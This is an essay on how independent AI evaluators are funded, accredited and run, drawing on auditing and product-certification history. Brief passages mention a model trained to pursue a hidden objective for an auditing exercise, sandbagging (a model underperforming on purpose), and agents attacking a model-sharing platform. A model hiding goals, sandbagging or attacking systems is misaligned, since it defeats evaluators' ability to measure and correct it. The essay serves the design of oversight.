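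A back-check will not always expose a false report. If AI test results vary so much between laboratories that back-checks expose only half of false reports, *q* drops to 0.1 and the loss has to exceed ten times the gain. A penalty also does not reduce bias that the tester is unaware of.

For an AI evaluator, the gain could be large. Suppose a favourable report makes a developer likely to renew a contract, and the likely renewal is worth $2 million to the evaluator. With *q* at 0.2, the loss would have to exceed $10 million, which could bankrupt a small non-profit. Reducing the gain by letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator is more practical. Regulators can also check more often. There are only a few frontier developers, so a second team could repeat half of the assessments at a tolerable cost. The loss would then only have to exceed twice the gain.

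### Where the money could come from

The main sources of funding differ in who chooses the tester and in how an unwelcome result could cost the tester money.

| Source | Who usually chooses the tester | How an unwelcome result could cost the tester |
|---|---|---|
| General taxes | Government | Politicians cut the budget |
| User fees | Government | Industry asks for easier terms when fees come up for renewal |
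| Industry levy | Regulator or independent fund | Developers with influence over the fund move money elsewhere |
| Insurance premiums | Insurer | A strict tester drives away the insurer's customers |
| Philanthropy | Donors, through their grants | Donors withdraw, or have investments at stake |
| Developer payment | Developer | No new contract |

Funding testers through taxes separates their income from the product most completely, but leaves that income exposed to politics. User fees, which a company pays a public agency to review its product, are a compromise with a long history. Steamboat owners paid them under the Steamboat Act of 1852.

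American drug companies have paid fees to their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), since 1992. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA charged about $4.3 million for an application with clinical data. The company owes the fee when it applies, so the FDA does not lose the money by rejecting the drug. But fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the drug programme, and Congress has to renew them every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, mostly about speed. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and few drugs are withdrawn, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, an industry could plausibly influence its reviewers through deadlines without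 influencing any single decision.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It bills a little over $300 an hour to review a licence application and charges more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor. Congress sets the commission's budget first, and the fees then reimburse the Treasury, so the commission cannot enlarge its budget by pleasing a particular company. The hourly bills can burden small applicants, though, and in 2024 Congress cut the rate for companies developing advanced reactors.

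A fee for each model would suit AI less well, because developers release new versions every few months and a large charge would tempt them to call a new model an update. A yearly levy on the whole company avoids this. The European Union already charges very large online platforms up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income to cover supervision, but a platform with no profit pays nothing. Many AI developers lose money, so their levy would have to be based on revenue or spending.

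*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company contribute a levy of 0.05 per cent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would provide the initial money. The plan copies two of the most important features of the Gujarat system, but it relies on voluntary contributions. A company that disliked a report could stop paying, which would give the non-profit a reason to avoid upsetting contributors. If the levy were set by law, companies could not withdraw their money in this way.

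Insurers such as Hartford, which insured boilers, lose money when they misjudge a risk, so Brundage and colleagues call them natural employers for auditors. But an insurer only needs to know about losses it would have to cover. It has much less reason to pay for tests of a catastrophe whose losses would exceed its policy limit.

### How AI evaluators get their money now

Brundage and colleagues describe a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. They do not recommend a particular replacement, because there is little evidence about the alternatives.

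METR, a US non-profit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' risk reports, relies on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder had earlier been open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

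METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens". These are in effect computing credits, since developers bill for model use by the token. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and its founder listed free access among the organisation's conflicting incentives. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money but uses its models every day could still lose free access that it relies on.

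Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, has moved towards commercial funding. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of $2,178,700, which followed earlier support in 2023. In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) reports a first funding round from investors and a new team that builds software for monitoring AI agents, though philanthropy still supports part of the research. Apollo argues that a non-profit could not grow fast enough to meet demand.

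That may be true, but the arrangement partly resembles Arthur Andersen's. Apollo evaluates developers' models, does joint research with them and wants to sell monitoring software to companies that build or use advanced agents. A developer that bought the software would have a second way to punish an unwelcome report. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. This is a safeguard, but it depends on those directors hearing about pressure from developers.

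Other groups have received large grants. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave Epoch AI $22.7 million. Epoch AI's *Support us* also lists a separate $600,000 for computing. FAR.AI, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, raised more than $30 million from several funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that this money is neutral. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections between AI companies, wealthy investors, the charities they fund and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the association that wrote the AEF-1 standard. Some donors also invest in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected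 those companies.

The comparison is fair when it comes to public trust, but a donor usually has less influence than a client. A foundation that supports an evaluator for several years does not decide after each report whether to hire it again. Donors may also push evaluators in the opposite direction from clients. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. So some critics expect these evaluators to be too gentle, while others may expect them to exaggerate the danger.

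Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) identifies more specific problems. AEF-1 includes a question about whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but none about recent employment or job offers. METR answered "No" to this question in an assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was discussing a job there. METR did not hide the talks, which it mentioned in its disclosures, but the AEF-1 question did not cover them. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Adopting a similar period would be an easy improvement to AEF-1.

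The standard also bars a developer from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is now assessing OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but Anthropic could still benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI.

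Goodfire, METR, Apollo and the non-profit research group Transluce will work inside OpenAI under agreements of November 2026. The agreements include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They give the assessors deeper access than usual, and OpenAI decides whether to invite them back. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who need access to future models may feel pressure to soften their findings. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, says Redwood is mostly free of this problem because losing its official relationships with developers would not threaten its survival. Few groups that need to study unreleased models are in that position. Future access is part of *g* in the honesty condition, and independent funding alone does not remove it.

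### What a levy could buy

If a government charged frontier developers 0.2 per cent of their revenue, it would raise $100 million a year on combined annual revenue of $50 billion. The table shows one way to spend it. The costs are round assumptions, with each full-time assessor costing $500,000 a year including overheads.

| Use | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 60 assessors working inside five developers | $30 million |
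| A second team that repeats a fifth of their work | $6 million |
| Computing | $30 million |
| Four laboratory trials with volunteers, at $4 million each | $16 million |
| Research on better tests | $8 million |
| Ten investigators kept free for incidents | $5 million |
| Administration | $5 million |

Sixty assessors would be a big increase. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20 in January 2026. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months in a pilot, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is two person-years of work, or $1 million at the assumed rate. The assessors in the table could carry out 30 such projects a year, or six per developer. Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

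The cost of computing is the least certain figure. If the fund bought tokens at the usual price, much of the $30 million would go back to the developers. It would be cheaper to require developers by law to supply a set amount of free computing to whichever assessor the fund appoints. A developer then could not withdraw access after a bad report.

Spending more on data and computing can make up for limited access to a model in some tests but not in others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with different amounts of computing, data and access to a model's internal workings. More data and computing helped most when the auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups equally. Access mattered most when they tried to detect whether a developer had substituted false answers. The first two experiments used small models built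 for the purpose, so they don't show exactly how much data or computing would make up for limited access to frontier AI, but the general point is probably right.

A levy would have to come with legal rights of access, because money alone would not give assessors enough to examine. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. At the assumed rate, their time cost about $40,000. A larger budget would have paid for more people and more weeks, but the investigators were also limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

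Someone also has to decide which assessors get the money. Developers know the most about their systems, but they should have no vote on who tests them. A government department could choose the assessors, but that would bring back the political pressure that a levy helps to avoid. An independent board seems best, with its income set by law for several years and no members who work for developers or own shares in them. It could publish a list of qualified assessors and choose among them by lottery within each speciality, so that a biologist isn't assigned to test cyber defences. Assignments of two or three years would give assessors time to learn a developer's systems.

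The board should probably also hire different people to run tests and to judge the overall risk. Buck argues that these jobs need different skills and that there is little benefit in one organisation doing both. Separating them would reduce bias too, because the people weighing the evidence would have no test results of their own to defend.

If the board of a central fund controls nearly all the money for testing, an evaluator that criticises the board's favourite methods could lose its funding at once. Philanthropy would still be useful to pay for tests that the board neglects and for repeats of some tests that it has already accepted.

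## Accrediting the testers and checking their work

A tester with a secure income can still be incompetent, careless or easy to fool, and a buyer who cannot judge a product usually cannot judge its tester either. Most industries therefore have another body oversee the tester. The steamboat act of 1852 used supervising inspectors for this, and the National Board examined inspectors of boilers on land, while the modern version is accreditation.

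### The layers above a tester

Two international standards define competence. ISO/IEC 17025, for laboratories, requires validated methods, calibrated instruments, an estimate of each result's uncertainty, and comparison with other laboratories where possible. The usual comparison is a proficiency test, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and looks for outliers. Under ISO/IEC 17065, which covers bodies that certify products, a certifier may not design, make or sell the products it certifies, or advise its clients on them. Anyone who evaluated a product cannot also decide whether to certify it.

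An accreditation body checks laboratories and certifiers against these standards. Britain's is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). EU law allows each member state only one, so that a certifier cannot look for a lenient accreditor at home. The United States has several. Governments then decide which certificates count in law. For many products, EU governments name private certifiers that may grant approval. These certifiers are called notified bodies because the government notifies the European Commission of its choice.

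| Body | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Laboratory or certifier | The product, or the maker's procedures |
| Accreditation body | The laboratory or certifier |
| Accreditation bodies of other countries | The accreditation body, through peer review |
| Government | Which bodies' findings have legal force |

An accreditor's assessors typically spend a few days at a laboratory every year or two. They read its procedures, check training and calibration records, watch staff carry out some tests, and trace a sample of past jobs through the files. They rarely test a product themselves or visit the factory that made it, and they are unlikely to hear a client ask for a kinder report. The laboratory also pays for the assessment, just as its clients pay for its tests. UKAS, the UK's national accreditor, depends on fees from the bodies it accredits, although a British laboratory cannot switch to a rival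 national accreditor.

### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the design file and whether PIP had a suitable quality system with matching records. The records listed an approved medical silicone, but from about 2001 PIP filled most of its implants with a much cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone.

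TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. Former employees described hiding the industrial silicone before the auditors came. The auditors never tested an implant or examined the company's business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, and government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. By then about 300,000 women had the implants. A British expert review in 2012 found that PIP's implants ruptured two to six times as often as other makes.

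A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and in 2017 the EU's highest court held that notified bodies like TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to investigate only if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. A notified body could therefore follow the rules and still miss a fraud that a laboratory test might have caught.

In 2013 the European Commission recommended surprise visits at least every three years, tests of samples, and a check that purchases of raw materials matched the number of finished products. It also had teams from several countries inspect the notified bodies. A 2017 regulation made surprise visits compulsory, at least once every five years, and obliged notified bodies to requalify under stricter rules. Too few did so in time, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for existing devices from 2024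 to 2027 or 2028. A regime that tightens its requirements for testers needs a plan for the years when few of them qualify.

### Certificates for the cladding on Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The cladding panels had a polyethylene core, which burns fiercely, and most of the insulation behind them was combustible too. Both products came with documents that made them look suitable for tall buildings.

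The Building Research Establishment (BRE) had tested the main insulation, made by Celotex, in 2014. The BRE was a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997. The test wall contained extra fire-resistant boards at critical points, but the BRE's report did not mention them. In its final report of September 2024, the public inquiry found that much of the BRE's work on external walls had lacked rigour since 1991 and that the organisation had sometimes accommodated customers at the expense of public safety. The problems began six years before privatisation, so private ownership cannot be the whole explanation.

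The British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, approved the cladding panels used at Grenfell in 2008, years before they were installed. Their maker, Arconic, withheld tests in which the panels burned far worse when bent into the shape that builders later used there, and the certifier did not insist on seeing all the test results. The inquiry blamed the certifier's incompetence and its ingrained willingness to accommodate customers. It also criticised LABC, the association of local authority building inspectors, for certifying insulation without proper checks.

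UKAS had accredited the BRE and the British Board of Agrément. The inquiry found that its assessments were not rigorous enough and relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed. That reliance is a weakness because a laboratory that leaves boards out of a test report will probably not tell its accreditor about them.

The inquiry recommended that certificates include all the supporting test results, that makers disclose a product's full testing history, and that a single construction regulator take charge of testing and certification. In February 2025 the government accepted a single regulator but refused to let the regulator certify products, because it would then be supervising its own work. The disclosure rules are the more useful idea for AI, because a developer could run an evaluation ten times and show an auditor only the best result.

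### The laboratory that tested voting machines

Until the mid-2000s, American voting machine makers chose and paid the laboratories that tested their machines, with the approval of an association of state election officials. The reports were confidential. Ciber, a Colorado company, tested more voting software than any other laboratory. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 made a new federal Election Assistance Commission responsible for accrediting laboratories, with NIST judging the laboratories' technical competence.

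In 2006 the commission's assessor found that Ciber was not following its own quality procedures and could not document that it had done all the required tests. The commission withheld accreditation but did not tell the public. That November people voted on machines that Ciber had passed, and they learned of the problem only when the *New York Times* reported it in January 2007. Ciber never gained accreditation. Its test records could not rule out a miscount, though the gaps in them do not mean that one occurred.

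Laboratories now have to meet ISO/IEC 17025 and additional requirements for voting systems, and the commission publishes test plans and reports. The commission also became willing to suspend laboratories openly. In October 2008, days before a presidential election, it suspended another laboratory, SysTest, for reasons that included unvalidated methods and unqualified staff. It lifted the suspension the following year. Manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratories that test their systems.

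### A regulator for auditors

Accreditors mostly check whether a tester has good procedures. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) also inspects individual audits to check whether the work supports the auditor's conclusion. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron scandal, as a private non-profit body. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it and appoints its five members.

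Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine and go through the auditor's working papers. In 46 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2023, and 39 per cent in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors usually pick risky ones. The board can fine a firm, bar an individual or cancel a registration. It publishes faults in particular audits, but keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

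The board gets nearly all of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, based on their size. An audit firm therefore can't punish the board by withholding payment.

Some countries would not let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, even those with clients listed in New York. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with ones the board could inspect. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, but this is better evidence that inspection works than most regimes have. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reform, and that those who left tended to do poorer work than those who stayed.

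Inspection works less well if the firm knows which jobs will be checked. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained the board's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees KPMG had hired. They then reviewed the working papers for those audits again. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors did not know which of their readings the colleges would repeat.

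The PCAOB is also vulnerable to politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate on procedural grounds. The SEC's chairman forced out the board's chair that July. The SEC then cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by about 9 per cent, to $362 million, and appointed a new chair and three other new members. The PCAOB still has its legal powers, but its compulsory fee did not stop the SEC from cutting its budget.

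### Private regulators that compete

The idea of licensing private verifiers for AI goes back largely to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They proposed a market in regulation:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those outcomes.
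3. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but may choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Clark and Hadfield thought legislators understood AI too poorly to write detailed rules and would be too slow to revise them. They thought private regulators could invent better methods, and that competition would give them a reason to do so.

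Competition could also give testers a reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to several current proposals, because developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned of a race to the bottom. New York's vehicle emissions tests provide some evidence for this concern. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars, even though the state licensed all of them.

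Clark and Hadfield's answer is the fourth step. A lenient regulator would lose its licence because its clients would cause more accidents. This could work for frequent harms, such as collisions involving self-driving cars, but it doesn't work for rare ones. Suppose a strict verifier keeps each client's risk of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year, a lax one allows 2 per cent, and each has five clients for three years. The chance of a clean record is 0.99<sup>15</sup>, or 86 per cent, for the strict verifier and 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or 74 per cent, for the lax one. The government would have no evidence of which verifier was better until a catastrophe happened, and in almost two cases out of three both records would still be clean after the three years.

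The government would therefore have to judge the verifiers' work directly, as the PCAOB does, and reward them sensibly. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled such a market with game theory. They warned against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adjust to how hard regulators were looking and regulators would have little reason to improve. They preferred to pay regulators routinely and withhold the money if the government found something they should have caught. The government would then have to check companies itself, which requires the expertise the market was supposed to supply.

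Fathom, a non-profit that promotes verification organisations and sponsored California's law on them, now concedes part of the point. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it favours compulsory checks for catastrophic risks and voluntary ones for ordinary injuries, and says a competitive market suits the voluntary checks better. That seems right. For catastrophic risks, someone other than the developer should assign the verifier.

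### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, has the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems or developers. By 1 January 2028 the agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending a body, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

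Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free of control by the company they assess. Testers may accept market-rate fees from that company, but not on terms that depend on the result. This rules out open bribes, but testers still face the ordinary pressure to please the company paying them.

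SB 813 does not require companies to use a verification organisation. A designated organisation must report to the state each year on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding, but the bill does not require the agency to observe its work or repeat any of its tests. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association that opposed the bill, complained that applicants need no minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods, and said it would prefer to build on existing international accreditation. The criticism is fair, though the agency could add such requirements to its criteria.

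The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An unregistered researcher could apparently still test a model for dangerous capabilities and publish the result, as long as the work was not a covered audit.

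Registered auditors have to follow these independence rules:

- They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though a reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie.
- They may not audit systems or controls that they materially designed, built or ran.
- Individuals may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on its audit.
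- Firms may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the company in the matter under audit.

The third rule would have kept the METR evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic off a covered audit of that company. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law does not, so an auditor can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

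Auditors must also keep their evidence for ten years and tell the client what they could not examine. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This avoids duplication, but those standards were developed for financial accounts, and following them does not show that a firm can assess a language model.

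Registration under AB 1405 involves no examination or inspection. Applicants list the standards they use and any accreditation they hold, and the agency can investigate if somebody reports misconduct. It can remove an offender from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem, and it can refer the case to the Attorney General. The state therefore depends heavily on complaints, but neither a satisfied developer nor its lenient auditor has any reason to make one. AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees if they report their firm, which may be its most useful provision.

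### The liability shield that disappeared

SB 813 originally offered developers much more protection from lawsuits. Under the March 2025 version, certification would have protected a developer and anyone using its system from claims for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have won damages from the company or the developer.

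Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, agreed to weaken its legal protection for developers of certified systems. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a presumption that these developers had taken reasonable care, which evidence could overturn. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) does not list this presumption among the bill's provisions.

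| Version | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Full defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care, open to challenge |
| January 2026 | No special effect |
| September 2026, as signed | An audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The final wording concerns the fact that an audit took place, so a plaintiff could presumably use a bad report as easily as a developer could use a good one. This is sensible, because a certificate that ended all lawsuits would most benefit the developers with the most to hide. But the Business Software Alliance rightly points out that SB 813 has no clear process for deciding which standards count as identified.

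Amendments in August also removed a planned state commission that would have written minimum and advanced safety standards, which leaves California with rules for auditors but little for them to audit. None of the several bills to require independent audits of AI had become law with that requirement intact by July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The committee's staff attributed this to the lack of rules about who may audit and to what standard. The California Chamber of Commerce and others objected to requiring audits because the field of AI auditing barely existed. The Business Software Alliance then called rules for auditors premature because the state had not decided which systems need audits. Either the audit requirements or the rules for auditors have to come first, and starting with the rules for auditors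 is reasonable.

### Virginia, Connecticut and Congress

Virginia is studying the question before it legislates. Under HB 797, signed in April 2026, a joint legislative commission must evaluate a framework for verification organisations, including whether anyone can measure the relevant risks and what other states do. If it recommends a framework, it must also consider whether the state could license the verifiers and which agency would do it. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) set a deadline of 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as its supporters hope.

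Connecticut has gone straight to a pilot, in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. In Congress, a draft bill of June 2026 would have required CAISI to license verifiers, set their qualifications, review their audits and suspend those that broke the rules. It would also have required large developers to hire a verifier. The bill's successor, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, kept the licensed verifiers. Reviewing audits as well as applications would make this system closer to the PCAOB than to California's registry, but CAISI would need many more staff.

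### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a firm could qualify to examine a developer's computer security without needing expertise in biological weapons.

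People who do this work disagree about who should run such a scheme. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance, a broad term for auditing, evaluation and related checks. The interviewees agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience in managing risk, but they disagreed about how much of each and about who should award the qualification. Some feared that fixed standards would narrow what auditors look at. Groves and colleagues suggest training in separate tracks, which fits the specialist endorsements.

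Part of the accreditation system already exists. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. But an accreditor using it checks whether a certifier can audit management systems. The accreditor could approve a certifier that had never found a dangerous capability in a model, much as TÜV Rheinland was qualified to audit the quality system of PIP, a breast implant maker, and never tested the gel in the implants.

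A proficiency test would reveal more. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. An accreditor could set applicants a similar exercise using models with planted faults, and include some models without faults to catch auditors who report a fault every time. The accreditor would need a steady supply of new models, because auditors would soon learn to recognise the old ones, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Even so, the exercise would test whether an auditor can find a fault, which neither of California's laws requires anyone to show.

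The accreditor should also reopen a sample of finished audits without warning, question the staff who did them, and have another team repeat the most important tests. It should announce suspensions immediately, which the Election Assistance Commission failed to do in 2006. To avoid the shortage of auditors that followed the EU's medical device reforms, it could let new firms start with narrow audits under supervision and give them wider licences as checks confirm their results.

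## Carrying out an evaluation of an AI system

Even an accredited evaluator with a secure income has to decide what to test, and how thoroughly, before reporting that a model is safe. An evaluation usually has seven steps. The evaluator and the developer define the claim to be tested, then agree on access and publication rights. The evaluator gets the model to perform as well as it can, runs the tests and reviews the developer's own evidence. The developer corrects factual errors, and the evaluator publishes. The steps overlap in practice, and the terms of the contract largely determine how much the public learns.

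### Defining the claim

To be testable, a claim about a model's safety must specify the version of the model, the tools it can use, whether its safeguards are on, the harm in question and the level of ability that would be a concern. "The model is safe" is too vague. As an example of a specific level of ability, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber risk if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal.

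The wording also affects how much evidence the evaluator needs. A single success can show that a model can do something, but no number of failures fully shows that it can't. After preliminary tests of its Astra model, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and stepped up work on safeguards and security as a result. This is a sensible way to treat a dangerous ability, because it makes the developer act before there is proof.

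A claim that a company's overall risk is low is much broader, and testing the models alone cannot establish it. The risk depends on what the models can do, what they tend to do, and whether the company would notice and stop harmful behavior.

### Four kinds of access

With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests to the model and sees its answers, as a customer does. This can reveal dangerous behaviour, but it shows little about why the behaviour occurs or how the model would respond to requests nobody tried.

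Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see part of how the model works, such as its written reasoning, or test a version that the public cannot use, such as one with its safeguards removed. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access with visible reasoning. The term is not precisely defined, so a report should list exactly what access the evaluator received.

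White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activity as it runs. Evaluators can look for internal signs of deception, alter parts of that activity, or train the model further to see what it can learn. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, where teams tried to find a model's hidden objective, every team that succeeded had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show which mattered more.

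Documentary access gives an evaluator training records, internal test results, incident logs, security plans and interviews with staff. The evaluator needs these to assess a company as well as a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, covered the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally and that outsiders cannot test. But the company writes most of the documents, and it could fool an auditor who only reads them, as the breast implant maker PIP fooled its certifier, TÜV Rheinland.

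Brundage and colleagues combine depth of access with breadth of inquiry in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They think all frontier AI should meet at least AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, and that the leading developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, if that information is accurate |
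| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on company statements and looks at the whole company | The company's overall risk is at a certain level, with some assumptions unchecked |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | The same, with much more confidence, though skilful deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Checks deeply enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important |

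By definition, an auditor can rule out significant deception only at AAL-4, so some doubt remains at AAL-3. Neither level is feasible yet, so anyone auditing a frontier developer today has to assume some honesty on the developer's part.

The evaluator and the developer should agree on publication rights when they agree on access, because a developer that has already seen an unwelcome result has a reason to bargain over how it is reported.

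### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. A model that can do a task may still fail it because it refuses, has poor tools, runs out of time or gets only one attempt, or because the task itself is broken. It may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

A test with too few attempts can miss what a model is able to do. In one of UK AISI's earlier cyber tests, a model had to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had a 34 per cent chance (0.7<sup>3</sup>) of seeing no success.

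The amount of computing a tester allows matters just as much. Several models in that comparison had more runs with a limit of 10 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, than with a limit of 100 million. On a harder network the institute built later, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. One of the cheaper runs cost about $50, which suggests it used roughly 20 million. A tester with a limit of 10 million would probably have reported that the model could not break in.

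Null results need careful wording. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. Because the challenges involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, the Elite result is useful evidence of GPT-6 Astra's limits with the tools and time Irregular gave it, but it does not show that a better-equipped attacker would fail. The difficulty labels are also a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones.

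A good evaluator removes safeguards when testing what a system can do, provides the tools an attacker would have, and checks whether a larger budget still improves the score. If it does, the system's ability is higher than the test measured.

### What a clean record can prove

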